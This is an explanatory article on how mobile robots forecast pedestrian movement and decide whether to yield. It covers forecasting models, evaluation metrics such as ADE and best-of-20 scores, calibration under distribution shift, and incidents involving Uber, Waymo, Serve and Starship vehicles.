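# When a Robot Should Yield to People Even if It Is Confident Where They Will Go

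## How a robot forecasts people and decides whether to yield

Mobile robots such as sidewalk delivery robots, warehouse and hospital carts, and driverless taxis now work in places built for people. When a robot and a person are heading for the same spot, one of them has to yield, or defer, which means letting the other go first by slowing, stopping or going around. Most software that decides when a robot should yield starts from a forecast, a prediction of where each nearby person will be over the next few seconds.

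Because the robot forecasts where people will go, it doesn't have to stop for everyone in sight. It can keep going if a person will almost certainly be somewhere else. But a high-probability forecast can still be wrong, and when it is, the person is usually harmed more than the robot. It is therefore unclear when a robot should yield even though its forecast shows a clear path.

When a pedestrian crosses a sidewalk with her eyes on her phone, a robot has to work out from her movement alone whether their paths conflict, and then act before anyone speaks. Yielding in this way differs from obeying an order. Someone who shouts "stop" has told the robot what she wants, and the only issue left is whether it complies.

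### One encounter at a crossing

In an example with invented but ordinary figures, a delivery robot is travelling along a sidewalk at 1.5 metres per second, and a woman is walking at 1.4 metres per second on a footpath that crosses the sidewalk ahead. Their routes overlap in a square 1.5 metres wide, called the conflict zone. The robot's front is 3 metres from the zone and the woman is 5.6 metres from it. If neither changes pace, the robot, which is 0.75 metres long, enters the zone after 2 seconds and clears it after 3.5. The woman reaches the zone after 4 seconds, half a second after the robot has left.

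Before a robot can forecast where people will go, it has to find them. *CoCoNav* (Guo, Ni and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to do this on a four-legged robot. One program detects pedestrians in the camera images, and another links the detections from image to image into a track for each person. The system then uses lidar, which measures distance with laser light, to place each track on a map. The whole process runs ten times a second and produces a short history of where each person has been.

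The robot feeds that history into a forecasting model. *Human Motion Trajectory Prediction* (Rudenko, Palmieri and colleagues, 2019) sorts these models into three families. Physics-based models use simple equations to project the person's current motion forward. Pattern-based models learn from recordings how people tend to move. Planning-based models estimate where the person wants to go and compute sensible routes there. Any of them can also use other cues, such as which way the person's head is turned, whether she seems aware of the robot, who else is walking nearby and the layout of the place.

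Software called the planner then picks the robot's movements. *How Human Motion Prediction Quality Shapes Social Robot Navigation Performance* (Stratton, Singamaneni and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which the forecasting models used 3.2 seconds of history to look 4.8 seconds ahead, and the planner sampled 2,000 possible paths for the robot. The planner penalized each path for the distance left to the goal, for intruding on people's personal space and for leaving the work area, with weights that set how much each penalty counted. The crossing robot could hold its speed, slow down and pass behind her, or stop short of the zone. If the forecast shows the zone empty, holding speed will usually score best, though that depends on how the designers have weighed a short delay against a possible collision.

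The robot then follows only the first small part of the winning path before planning again. The planner in *CoCoNav* runs 50 times a second. The robot can therefore cancel a decision to go while it still has room to stop. Streeter (2026), in *Safety at Serve, from Principle to Practice*, puts the braking of Serve Robotics' delivery robots at about half the acceleration of gravity. A robot with such brakes stops in about a quarter of a metre from 1.5 metres per second. From the company's advertised top speed of about 11 mph, it needs about 2.5 metres, not counting reaction time.

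The crossing robot can still stop short of the zone for about 1.8 seconds. If it brakes later than that, it stops in her way. At the 1.8-second mark she is 3 metres from the zone, and if she speeds up from an ordinary walk to a hurried one, a little over 1.8 metres per second, she arrives while the robot is still inside. Constant replanning can make up for a bad forecast only while the robot still has room to respond.

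### What a forecast looks like

The simplest forecast is a single path, which gives one position for each moment and no measure of uncertainty. For the woman at the crossing, this forecast might put her 0.7 metres short of the zone when the robot leaves it.

A Gaussian forecast spreads a bell curve around that position. If the curve's standard deviation along her line of travel is 0.4 metres, there is about a 4% chance that she has already reached the zone. But a single bell curve works badly when a person faces a choice. If she might walk straight on or turn off toward a shop, the curve is centred between the two paths, where she will almost certainly not be.

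Several weighted paths handle that better. Say the model gives a 70% chance that she keeps her pace, a 25% chance that she slows and turns off, and a 5% chance that she hurries for a bus at 1.75 metres per second, which would bring her to the zone after 3.2 seconds. The robot then has a 95% chance of getting through first. Whether the remaining 5% affects the robot depends on how the forecast is passed to the planner. One of the models that Stratton and colleagues tested produces several weighted futures, but their planner received only a single path, sampled from the most likely one. Such a planner would probably never receive the path to the bus.

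A reachable set contains every position she could get to in a given time, under stated limits on her speed or acceleration, and assigns no probabilities to them. If the designers assume that she cannot exceed 1.5 metres per second, she can cover at most 5.25 metres before the robot has left, so she cannot reach the zone. If they assume she could jog at 2.5 metres per second, she could cover 8.75 metres and the robot must wait. The decision changes at 1.6 metres per second, so the method's safety depends on the speed limit the designers choose.

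### Scoring a forecast

Researchers usually grade forecasts by average displacement error, or ADE, the mean distance between where the model put a person and where she actually was:

ADE = (1/T) × Σ ‖forecast position at time t − actual position at time t‖

T is the number of moments compared, and the sum runs over all of them. Suppose the model predicts that the woman will walk steadily, covering 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 metres after 1, 2 and 3 seconds. She hurries instead, and covers 1.75, 3.5 and 5.25 metres. The errors are 0.35, 0.70 and 1.05 metres, and the ADE is their mean, 0.70 metres.

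Suppose instead that she walks more slowly than forecast and covers 1.05, 2.1 and 3.15 metres. The three errors are the same size as before, so the ADE is again 0.70. In the first case she walks into the zone while the robot is in it, but in the second she arrives almost two seconds after it has left.

Stratton and colleagues also warn that a forecast that underestimates a walker's speed can lead a robot to cut in front of her. They tested how much ADE matters by having eighty people, working in pairs, build towers of blocks in a room 3.5 metres square while a robot drove back and forth among them, using a different forecasting method in each of five trials. Lower ADE went with slightly lower productivity for the people and for the team as a whole. A robot that ignored people entirely beat the two most elaborate methods on team productivity. This doesn't show that robots should ignore people,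 because the researchers had capped the robot's speed at 0.3 metres per second, slow enough for people to dodge it, and people felt less discomfort with one of those two methods than with the robot that ignored them. But the results do make a low ADE weak evidence that a robot will behave well around people.

### Confidence and what can undermine it

A forecast's confidence is the probability that the model attaches to it, here 95% that the robot clears the zone before the woman arrives. The model computes this figure from its own assumptions and past data. Calibration is how closely such figures match what happens. If the model gave 95% in a thousand encounters, and the person stayed out of the way in about 950 of them, it is well calibrated at that level. Calibration doesn't identify the roughly 50 encounters that will go wrong. Guo and colleagues observe that it also doesn't settle how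 the robot should act on the uncertainty once it has been measured.

Calibration may also not hold outside the conditions in which it was checked. A distribution shift is a difference between those conditions and the ones the robot meets in use. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, reports two examples from a talk by MJ Burk Chun, a co-founder of Serve. The company had tuned its robots' routing to the fast, busy intersections of Los Angeles, and it worked poorly in Miami Beach, where drivers cruise. Another robot stopped in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data had not prepared it for. A shift is worse when the robot's stated confidence stays high, because a robot that stops at least makes the problem obvious.

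A misspecified model cannot represent what the person is actually doing, however much data it receives. If the crossing robot's model included only walking on and turning off, it would give hurrying for the bus a probability of zero. More recordings would improve its estimates for those two possibilities but would never add a third. Forecasting models usually rule out some behavior. Rudenko and colleagues assume that people move toward goals and do not behave erratically, and they call this assumption typical because forecasting would otherwise be much harder or even ill-posed. People who stumble or turn back for a dropped glove do not fit this assumption.

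### Three errors that look alike from outside

A bystander who sees a robot drive into someone's path cannot tell why it happened. The robot may have failed to detect the person in time, forecast her movement wrongly, or forecast it correctly but responded badly, and each of these failures needs a different fix.

On January 23, 2026, a driverless Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California. According to NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, the child had run out from behind a double-parked SUV and had minor injuries. According to Waymo, as quoted in Education Week (2026), the car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 before contact. If so, the car had no record of her movement to base a forecast on until shortly before the collision. Because a forecast covers only the people the sensors have detected, a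 better model of how children walk would not have helped much, but driving more slowly past parked cars at school drop-off time might have.

A robot can also misread something other than a person, such as a traffic signal, and cause injuries without hitting anyone. In October 2026 a delivery robot in Tallinn, Estonia, entered a crossing against a red light, and a bus driver braked hard to avoid it. Daily Baltic's *Delivery robot collision injures up to nine bus passengers* (2026) reports that up to nine people were hurt. The robot's operator, Starship Technologies, said the robot misread the signal, partly because of night-time lighting and an illuminated advertisement, according to The Machine Record's *A Starship Technologies delivery robot entered a pedestrian crossing*.

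The other two errors both occurred within six seconds in Tempe, Arizona, on March 18, 2018, when an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road away from any crosswalk. The NTSB, the US agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the sequence from the car's records. The radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. Over the next four seconds, the software switched back and forth between labelling her a vehicle, an unknown object and a bicycle. It expected unknown objects to stay still, and vehicles and bicycles to continue along their lane. Each time the label changed, the software also discarded her track, including the sideways movement that would have shown she was crossing. The software could have used her observed speed to predict that she would cross away from a crosswalk, but only while it classified her as a pedestrian, which it never did.

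At 1.2 seconds before impact, the system finally forecast correctly that she would be in the car's path, but it did not brake immediately. Uber's engineers worried about violent braking for false alarms, so they had designed the system to wait one second while it checked the hazard or the human operator took over. By then, full braking could no longer prevent the crash, and the system was not designed to brake hard just to make a crash less severe. It began to slow the car gently, and the car hit her at 39 mph. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* gives the probable cause as the operator's failure to watch the road because she was looking at her phone. Uber still fixed both faults in the software. The system now keeps an object's track when the label changes, and it brakes hard even when it can only reduce the force of a collision.

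### Why stopping does not settle the matter

Stopping whenever it is in doubt can cause a robot to collide with the person it is trying to yield to. In September 2025 Mark Chaney, who has cerebral palsy, was riding a mobility scooter in West Hollywood when a Serve delivery robot repeatedly moved into his way. Disability Scoop's *A Delivery Robot Collided With A Man With Cerebral Palsy* (2025) reports the company's explanation that the system meant to predict pedestrians' intentions and give them right of way had instead caused the robot to impede him. The robot then sensed a person close by and came to a full stop, its fail-safe state, and Chaney, who was accelerating to get around it, ran into it.

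If the crossing robot yields to the woman, it loses about three seconds. One such delay is trivial, but on a crowded sidewalk the robot would have to wait every few steps, and in the extreme it freezes because it finds no path safe enough to take. Going first, however, can make people nearby uncomfortable. At the French site of the block-tower study, faster and more direct driving was associated with greater discomfort among the people around the robot.

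The robot's 95% confidence in its forecast would be the same whether the robot weighed 25 kilograms or 225, and whether the person at the crossing was a sprinter or a man on crutches. It would also be the same if the model didn't account for people running for buses. To decide who goes first, the robot needs to consider how much harm a collision would do, what would be lost by waiting, and whether the model is reliable in this place and with this person.

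## How well robots predict where people will walk

On the standard test of pedestrian forecasting, the best recent models are off by about 20 centimetres on average. In Stratton and colleagues' block-tower experiment, errors ranged from about 0.9 to 1.5 metres. The experiment was harder than the test, but the two figures also measure different things. The experiment's figure is closer to what a robot relies on when it decides whether to yield.

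### How the main methods work

Constant velocity is the simplest method that allows for movement. It measures the step between a person's last two positions and repeats it. If positions arrive every 0.4 seconds and the woman at the crossing has just moved 0.56 metres, the model predicts she will move another 0.56 metres in the same direction at each future step. The method needs no training and doesn't account for other people, but it is sensitive to noise. If the sensor misplaces her latest position by 5 centimetres, the forecast starts 5 centimetres off and each step adds another 5, so after twelve steps it is about 65 centimetres out.

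The social force model, which Dirk Helbing and Péter Molnár published in 1995, treats pedestrians as particles. A person's goal pulls her forward, while walls and other people push her away, more strongly the closer they are. The program adds up the forces, updates her velocity, moves her a short distance and repeats. The predicted path can therefore bend around an obstacle, but someone has to choose the strength of each force. *TrajEvo* (Zhao, Hua and colleagues, 2025) reports an average error of 1.06 metres for this model on the standard test, compared with 0.52 metres for a model that assumes people keep walking at the same speed in the same direction.

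Neural networks learn these influences from recordings instead. Social LSTM (2016) gives each pedestrian a recurrent network, which processes their positions one at a time and keeps a running summary of their walk. It also divides the area around each pedestrian into a grid and feeds their network the summaries of the people in each cell. Social GAN (2018) adds random numbers to the input so that it can predict many different paths from the same history. During training, a second network learns to distinguish those paths from real ones, which pushes the first toward more realistic output.

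Trajectron++ (2020) represents the scene as a graph, with a node for each person or vehicle and links between those that may affect each other. Recurrent networks keep a running summary of each node's history and links, and the model outputs a weighted mixture of bell curves over future positions. Transformers replace the running summary with attention, which calculates how much weight to give each person's past positions in the forecast. The Human Scene Transformer uses attention to predict several joint futures, each with a path for everyone in the scene and one probability for that set of paths.

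Newer models use techniques from other branches of AI. MoFlow (2025) turns random numbers into a plausible path in a single step, much as an image generator turns noise into a picture. LMTraj-SUP uses a language model to predict paths, and its scores are close to the best in the 2025 survey *Large Foundation Models for Trajectory Prediction in Autonomous Driving*.

Other teams want models that work in places they were not trained for. *OmniTraj* (Gao, Luan and colleagues, 2025) trains a transformer on many datasets and gives it each recording's frame rate as an input, which cuts errors by over 70% in some difficult transfers. *Towards Predicting Any Human Trajectory In Context* (Fujii, Saito and Hachiuma, 2025) gives its model examples of how people have moved in the new place, so it adapts without retraining.

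### The ETH/UCY test

Researchers compare most of these models on ETH/UCY, a set of five outdoor scenes filmed from above. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* (2026) lists three scenes from Cyprus, released in 2007, and two from Switzerland, released in 2009. *Recent Advances in Multi-Agent Human Trajectory Prediction* (Finet, Da Silva Martins and colleagues, 2025) counts 2,206 pedestrians in 54.5 minutes of recording and finds that ETH/UCY is still the field's most cited dataset.

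The model receives eight positions, covering 3.2 seconds, and forecasts the next twelve, covering 4.8 seconds. Researchers train it on four scenes and test it on the fifth, repeat this with each scene as the test scene, and average the results.

The test supplies clean positions from an elevated camera, but a robot on a sidewalk has to estimate positions from its own moving sensors, and those estimates have jitter and gaps. The test scenes also contain no robots, so they don't show whether people would walk around one. The pedestrians in them are unusually easy to predict because they mostly walk purposefully and cooperate with one another.

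*What the Constant Velocity Model Can Teach Us About Pedestrian Motion Prediction* (Schöller, Aravantinos and colleagues, 2019) found that a constant velocity model had an average displacement error (ADE) of 0.39 metres, lower than the 0.44 and 0.45 metres of the two best neural networks that gave a single forecast.

They traced part of the networks' error to the layout of the scenes. In the Hotel scene, most people walk up and down the image, but in the other four most walk across it. Networks trained on those four predicted sideways movement in Hotel too. A plain recurrent network was off by 2.91 metres in Hotel, compared with 0.27 for the constant velocity model. When the team trained a simpler network on relative movements and randomly rotated the training paths, its error in Hotel fell from 1.59 metres to 0.30.

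The extra information that networks receive also barely improved their forecasts. They predicted as well from a person's latest movement as from the full history, and giving them the true future positions of the person's twelve nearest neighbors didn't help either. Schöller and colleagues concluded that interactions are either too complex to predict or rarely change where people go. That may be true in these recordings, but a robot's decision to yield concerns the few seconds in which two paths meet, and those seconds count for very little in an average over mostly straight walks.

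### Why best-of-20 scores flatter a model

Most papers don't score a single forecast. They let the model produce twenty, compare each with what the person did, and keep only the smallest error:

minADE₂₀ = the smallest of ADE₁, ADE₂, …, ADE₂₀

Suppose a model predicts twenty paths for the woman at the crossing. In nineteen, she reaches the conflict zone after the robot has left, and in one, she hurries and gets there first. If she does hurry, the model's score is nearly perfect, because only the path closest to her actual one counts. But the robot had to choose before she did, and it probably went ahead. *Trajectory Prediction via Bayesian Intention Inference under Unknown Goals and Kinematics* (2025) makes the same objection, that a planner has to act on the forecasts it has and cannot pick the closest one afterwards.

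The rule has a reasonable purpose. When a person might go left or right, a model that offers both paths is more useful than one that commits to the wrong one, and a single-forecast score would miss this. A planner that considers all twenty paths could benefit from the variety. But the score also rewards variety that isn't based on any knowledge of the person. Schöller and colleagues made a constant-velocity model produce twenty paths by adding random changes of direction, with a standard deviation of 25 degrees. Its error fell from 0.39 metres to 0.28, which beat Social GAN's 0.32. The score also ignores the probabilities attached to the paths. As *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell, 2026) points out, it therefore reveals little about the forecast distribution as a whole.

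In *Evaluating Pedestrian Trajectory Prediction Methods with Respect to Autonomous Driving*, Uhlemann, Fent and Lienkamp (2023) scored five neural models on the best of twenty predicted paths and on a single predicted path. AgentFormer, a transformer, ranked first on the best of twenty, with an error of 0.233 metres, but second last on a single path. Trajectron++ was the most accurate network on a single path, with an error of 0.555 metres, but a constant-velocity model was more accurate, at 0.52 metres.

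The networks tended to forecast movement for people who were standing still. In the paper's example of a pedestrian switching between standing and walking, every method failed, including constant velocity. Someone who waits at a kerb and then steps out makes the same switch, and a robot that predicts she will keep standing will treat the path as clear.

### Where the scores stand now

Under the best-of-20 rule, some networks now predict much better than constant velocity. In Zhao and colleagues' comparison, constant velocity with random changes of direction has an error of 0.47 metres, while Trajectron++ has 0.31 and MoFlow 0.20. Social GAN does worse, at 0.61. *ART* (2026), *Socialality Anchors* (2026) and *Controllable Crowd Generation through World-Model Planning* (2026) all still score their forecasts by the best of twenty.

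Results for single forecasts are scarcer and more mixed. In *Unified Pedestrian Path Prediction Using Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model that infers what pedestrians are aiming for has errors between 0.37 and 0.95 metres in the five scenes. That averages about 0.58, no better than the 0.52 that both Uhlemann and Zhao found for constant velocity. (Schöller's lower figure of 0.39 is probably due in part to shorter forecasts, since that team kept some recordings that ended early.)

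Al-Tawil, Jung and Al-Hamadi (2026), in *Real-Time Human Trajectory Prediction from RGB-D for Mobile Robots Using Bi-Mamba*, report a much lower error of 0.29 metres for a network small enough to run on a robot's own computer. They describe this as a single-forecast result, but the caption for their example forecasts refers to the best prediction among several samples. Their comparison also leaves out constant velocity, and the error they list for at least one rival model matches that rival's best-of-20 score in Zhao's table. The network may well be more accurate than constant velocity, but it is hard to tell by how much. On sharp turns, the network gets the initial direction right but then forecasts too gentle a curve.

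The gap between the two kinds of score also appears in data recorded from a robot. In *Legs Over Arms* (2026), the baseline model's best predicted path was off by 0.39 metres and its most likely path by 0.71. Adding the positions of people's leg joints reduced these errors to 0.34 and 0.61 metres, so knowing how someone is stepping helps somewhat in predicting where they will go next.

The ranking of models can change in a new place. Zhao and colleagues tested models trained on ETH/UCY on drone footage of a campus, measuring errors in pixels. In one of the five training splits, constant velocity was off by 18.8 pixels, MoFlow by 17.3 and Trajectron++ by 46.8. The best result, 12.2, came from a short program that a language model had written and improved over many rounds. *Schrödinger's Cat* (2026) describes a general model of how things in a scene move. Without any training for prediction,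 it did about as well as Social LSTM on the same footage. A robot maker therefore can't assume that the model with the best published score will predict best on a particular sidewalk.

### Better forecasts in the same robot

In *From Crowd Motion Prediction to Robot Navigation in Crowds*, Poddar, Mavrogiannis and Srinivasa (2023) tested whether a more accurate forecast makes a robot behave better. They ran the same planner on a self-balancing robot with three kinds of forecast: constant velocity, one sample from Social GAN, and twenty samples from Social GAN. With twenty samples, the planner scored each possible movement against every sampled future and averaged the scores. The robot crossed a 3.6 by 4.5 metre room in three situations: three people walking about normally, one person walking straight at a steady pace without regard to collisions, and one person crossing and quickly turning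 back.

Twenty samples gave the lowest error in every situation, although the team appears to have counted only the best of the twenty. A single sample had a lower error than constant velocity when people walked normally (0.36 metres against 0.39). Its error was higher in the two situations where the robot most needs a good forecast: when the person ignored the robot (0.39 against 0.33) and when the person turned back (0.50 against 0.46).

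None of this made a significant difference to how close the robot came to people or how long it took. With only ten or twenty trials per method in each situation, the experiment could have missed a modest benefit. Users did remark informally that the robot felt safer and more comfortable with Social GAN. The team's explanation is that even the best forecasts were often nearly a metre off, which is too much in such a small room.

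Stratton and colleagues followed this up with the much larger block-tower study. Forty of its eighty participants shared a room with a slim 24.5-kilogram robot at the University of Michigan, and the other forty with a 226.8-kilogram robot in Toulouse. Participants worked in pairs, collecting blocks from opposite sides of the room, so they kept crossing the path of the robot, which drove from table to table as if checking their progress. The researchers varied the order of the forecasting methods, and participants rated their discomfort and workload after each trial.

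| Forecasting method | What the planner assumed about people | ADE in Michigan (m) | ADE in Toulouse (m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | There is nobody in the room | – | – |
| Static | They stay where they are | 1.44 | 1.25 |
| Constant velocity | They keep their present speed and direction | 1.15 | 0.93 |
| Human Scene Transformer | They follow one path sampled from the most likely joint future | 1.20 | 1.09 |
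| CoHAN | They and the robot cooperate to avoid each other | 1.51 | 0.95 |

The constant-velocity model was still the most accurate at both sites, seven years after Schöller's result. The researchers had expected lower errors to bring higher productivity, less workload and less discomfort. Instead, productivity fell slightly as errors fell, and average displacement error (ADE) was not significantly related to participants' ratings of workload or discomfort. When errors were lower, people accelerated less abruptly, and their paths were more direct in Michigan but less direct in Toulouse.

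A bad forecast can make a robot too cautious, which may help explain the productivity result. With the static forecast, the robot took more roundabout paths and reached fewer goals. Across the study, people walked faster when the robot took a longer route. The robot can also increase forecast errors by blocking someone's way, because a person who has to stop or turn is harder to forecast.

### Why a speed error matters more than its size suggests

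Stratton and colleagues also grouped forecasts with nearly the same ADE and found that they differed widely in how well they matched the person's speed and the directness of her path. Such differences matter for yielding. Over the standard twelve steps, a forecast with the right direction but a constant speed error has an ADE of roughly 2.6 seconds times that error. A steady error of 0.2 metres per second would therefore produce an ADE of 0.52 metres, which is constant velocity's score on ETH/UCY.

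At the crossing, the robot expects the woman to walk at 1.4 metres per second and reach the conflict zone half a second after the robot has left. If she walks at 1.6 metres per second, she arrives just as it leaves, with no margin. If she walks at the expected speed but drifts at 0.2 metres per second toward the side the robot came from, she passes behind it with more room than expected. The average displacement error (ADE) is 0.52 metres in both cases.

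If a robot underestimates a pedestrian's speed, it predicts she will be too far back along her path at every future moment. The gap in front of her then seems to stay open longer than it will, and driving through it is often the option the planner ranks highest. If the robot overestimates her speed, the gap seems to close too early, and the robot waits unnecessarily.

Replanning only partly corrects an underestimate of a pedestrian's speed. A constant-velocity model uses her current speed for the whole forecast, so while she is speeding up, each new forecast is also too slow.

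A low speed limit makes a collision milder but keeps the robot in people's way longer. At 0.3 metres per second, the limit in the study, the smaller robot needs about three seconds to clear a strip 60 centimetres wide. A person walking at 1.4 metres per second covers more than four metres in that time, which is more than the width of the room.

### People made less room for the robot than it made for them

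Some forecasts show a clear path only because they are based on the assumption that the person will make room for the robot. CoHAN plans paths for the robot and the people together, assuming that both will adjust. The Human Scene Transformer is not explicitly built on this assumption, but it was trained on recordings in which pedestrians make way for one another.

To check whether people do this for robots, Stratton and colleagues calculated a responsibility score. The score is positive when a person or robot moves to avoid a coming collision, negative when the move makes the collision more direct, and zero when the course is unchanged or no collision is coming. In Michigan, the robot scored 0.032 toward people and people scored −0.041 toward the robot. In Toulouse, the scores were 0.183 and 0.024. People took significantly less responsibility than the robot at both sites, and in Michigan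 they moved, on average, slightly toward a collision.

Participants in Michigan often ignored the small robot and reached around it to place a block, while those in Toulouse more often gave way to the large one. The researchers suspect that the robots' size explains some of the difference, but the two groups also differed in age and country, so the study can't separate the causes. CoHAN's error was 1.51 metres in Michigan and 0.95 metres in Toulouse, the largest difference of any method, which fits the idea that it predicts less accurately when people don't cooperate.

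When a robot is deciding whether to yield, this kind of error is worse than ordinary inaccuracy. If the robot goes first because its model predicts that the woman will slow down for it, but she expects the robot to stop, the prediction is wrong just when the robot is relying on it.

Participants may have ignored the robot because it was safe to do so. It moved at about a fifth of walking pace, and the room was so small that they met it constantly and had time to learn how it moved. People might give more room to a delivery robot at full speed, or they might misjudge it and step in front of it. All the participants whose ages the study reports were under 40, so it provides little evidence about older pedestrians.

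The study may also underrate the learned model. The researchers deliberately didn't retrain it for the room, and the version they used had been trained on a single ETH/UCY scene with no robots and far more space. A retrained model might have done better, especially if the planner had used all twenty of the model's predicted futures instead of one. However, a motion-capture system gave every method people's exact positions, an advantage no robot on a sidewalk has.

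## When a forecast is more confident than it should be

A robot can cope with an inaccurate forecast if it has a good estimate of the likely error, because it can then leave a wider gap or wait. A forecast is dangerous when it is wrong but has a small stated uncertainty, because the planner then won't leave extra room. Researchers can measure how often this happens in recordings of people walking, but rarer errors require more recordings.

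### Testing the confidence of a forecast

Many models forecast a two-dimensional Gaussian for each future moment, with a centre μ and a covariance Σ, which describes how far the bell curve spreads in each direction. To compare it with the person's actual position x, researchers calculate the squared Mahalanobis distance:

d² = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

d² is the squared distance from the centre, measured in standard deviations instead of metres. If the curve lines up with the direction of travel, d² = (forward error / forward standard deviation)² + (sideways error / sideways standard deviation)².

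If a model's curves are right, its d² values follow the chi-squared distribution with two degrees of freedom, one for each direction. The share of people with a d² of c or less should then be 1 − e^(−c/2). About 39% should fall within one standard deviation, 86% within two and 99% within three. (The more familiar 68% and 95% apply to errors along a single line.)

Suppose the robot at the crossing forecasts where the woman will be after 3.5 seconds, when it expects to clear the conflict zone. The forecast's standard deviation is 0.4 metres forward and 0.2 metres sideways. She ends up 0.6 metres farther ahead than forecast and 0.1 metres to one side, so d² = (0.6/0.4)² + (0.1/0.2)² = 2.5. A correct model would produce a value of 2.5 or less 71% of the time, so this result is ordinary.

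If she hurries at 1.75 metres per second instead of 1.4, she is 1.2 metres ahead of the forecast and d² is about 9.4. A correct model would produce a value that large in fewer than one forecast in a hundred. One such case doesn't show that the model is wrong, but if 50 of 1,000 pedestrians had values that large, the model would be badly overconfident.

The test pools the results for everyone, so a model can pass even if its regions are too large for people who keep walking straight and too small for people who are about to turn.

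### How training produces the wrong confidence

Most Gaussian forecasters learn by minimizing the negative log-likelihood, a penalty that is high when the model gave a low probability to the place where the person went. Leaving out a constant, the penalty for one position is:

½ log(det Σ) + ½ d²

The first term favors small regions because it grows with the region's size, while the second favors large ones because it grows when people end up far outside the region. In theory, the two balance at the right size, which for a circular bell curve means a variance in each direction equal to half the mean squared error.

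But the balance depends on the network's errors on its training recordings. A network that has partly memorized those recordings makes smaller errors on them than on new ones, so the regions it learns are too small for the new ones. If its typical error doubles on new people, a region meant to contain 90% of them will contain only about 44%.

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also point to problems in training. A network can often lower the penalty more easily by moving the centre than by learning a sensible spread, and it may favour one term of the penalty so heavily that its regions are much too small or much too large. The penalty also always rewards a smaller d², although a correct model should produce a wide range of d² values.

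They therefore designed a training penalty that measures the gap between the model's d² values and the chi-squared distribution. It also includes the error in the centre, so that the model still has to predict accurately. They tried the penalty on a plain recurrent network, Social LSTM and two graph networks, Social-STGCNN and DSTIGCN. For comparison, they also tested a version of Social LSTM with an extra penalty on Mahalanobis distance. They trained each model on 70% of an ETH/UCY scene and tested it on the rest. The table gives the average share of people inside each region for two of the networks.

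| Model and training penalty | Inside the 39% region | Inside the 86% region | Inside the 99% region |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social LSTM, usual penalty | 54% | 78% | 89% |
| Social LSTM, usual penalty plus Mahalanobis distance | 74% | 92% | 96% |
| Social LSTM, new penalty | 48% | 83% | 94% |
| DSTIGCN, usual penalty | 37% | 62% | 77% |
| DSTIGCN, new penalty | 43% | 85% | 96% |

With the usual penalty, Social LSTM's inner region was too large and its outer regions were too small. One would expect this pattern if most people walk almost exactly as forecast and a few do something quite different, which a single bell curve represents poorly. A robot deciding whether to go first depends on the outer region. Even with the new penalty, 4% to 6% of people were outside a region that should have excluded only 1%.

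Better calibration didn't always mean more accurate forecasts. In the ETH scene, the new penalty roughly halved DSTIGCN's calibration error but raised its average displacement error (ADE) from 1.14 to 3.25 metres. The team blames overfitting to a small scene. The uncertainty estimates from a model like this are more reliable, but they are so wide that a robot using them may have to wait for people who were never going to be in its way.

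Models that don't use a single bell curve also have calibration problems. *DD-MDN* (2026) scores several of them for reliability, where 100% means stated and observed frequencies match. On drone footage of a campus, MoFlow, which has one of the lowest best-of-20 errors, averaged 87.6%, and its lowest score was 77.9%. The paper's own model, which calibrates itself during training, averaged 94.3%.

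### What better calibration did for a robot

Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues then tested a simulated robot among the recorded crowds, in 44 to 108 scenarios per scene. Its planner used the forecast regions to keep the estimated collision risk below a limit. The new penalty raised the share of successful trips in 10 of the 16 combinations of network and scene, and lowered it in 5.

The clearest gain was with Social-STGCNN in the university scene, where collisions fell from 29% of scenarios to 15%. In the ETH scene, collisions fell from 20% to 9% with DSTIGCN, but the robot took about twice as long to reach its goal. Collisions there rose from 9% to 16% with Social LSTM. Each of these differences amounts to a handful of collisions, so some may be due to chance. The rates don't indicate how often real robots would collide with people, because the planner tolerated an estimated collision risk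 of up to 20% with each person at each step.

Calibration usually seems to help when the robot works where its model was trained. To see what happens elsewhere, the team trained DSTIGCN on three scenes and tested it on the fourth. With the usual penalty, the average gap between stated and observed coverage grew from 11 percentage points to 20. With the new penalty, it grew from 6 to 15. The recalibrated model was less reliable in a new scene than the ordinary model was in a familiar one.

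In the ETH scene, the model with the usual penalty had a lower ADE when it trained on the other scenes, 0.93 metres instead of 1.14, probably because it had more data to learn from. But its calibration gap grew from 16 points to 27, which a company that checked only the ADE would have missed, concluding that the model had improved.

### New places and busier scenes

Researchers have measured the effect of moving to a new place more than that of any other distribution shift. *Unveiling Transferability in Trajectory Prediction via Latent Scene Embeddings* trained a model on each of 24 datasets and tested it on each of the others, 552 pairs in all. It also trained a separate network to measure how much the datasets differed. The more a new dataset differed from the training data, the larger the error tended to be, with a rank correlation of 0.81 (1 would mean that the two rankings matched exactly).

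The pedestrian datasets differed greatly from most of the others. This is a problem for makers of sidewalk robots, because driving data is far more plentiful. Each of the five ETH/UCY pedestrian scenes supplied about 4,000 samples, while Waymo's driving dataset supplied 576,000.

A model's probabilities can also become less useful in a new city. Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, describe a model that ranks 415 possible paths for a car by probability. The path closest to the car's real one ranked about 12th on average when they trained and tested the model in Boston, and about 18th when they trained it in Singapore and tested it in Boston. They designed the model to estimate its uncertainty well, and it still did better than the alternatives they tried.

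The accuracy of simple models can depend less on where they are used. *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2026) reports that the errors of a constant-velocity model for cars were nearly the same in Boston and Singapore. In both cities, 90% of its forecasts for six seconds ahead were within about 24 metres of the car's actual position. The model had learned nothing about either city that could be wrong in the other, although with errors that large it had little accuracy to lose.

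Forecasts can also get worse in busy scenes without any change of city. In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) kept out of training the 15% of Waymo's driving scenes with the most road users who had no effect on what the self-driving car did. They then deleted those road users from the test scenes, which ideally should not have changed the forecasts for the car. Averaged over five models, the error in the forecast final position was 21% higher than in familiar scenes. When the same data was split at random, the difference was under 1%. Other differences between busy and familiar scenes may explain part of the increase, but the result suggests that models also rely on details that shouldn't matter.

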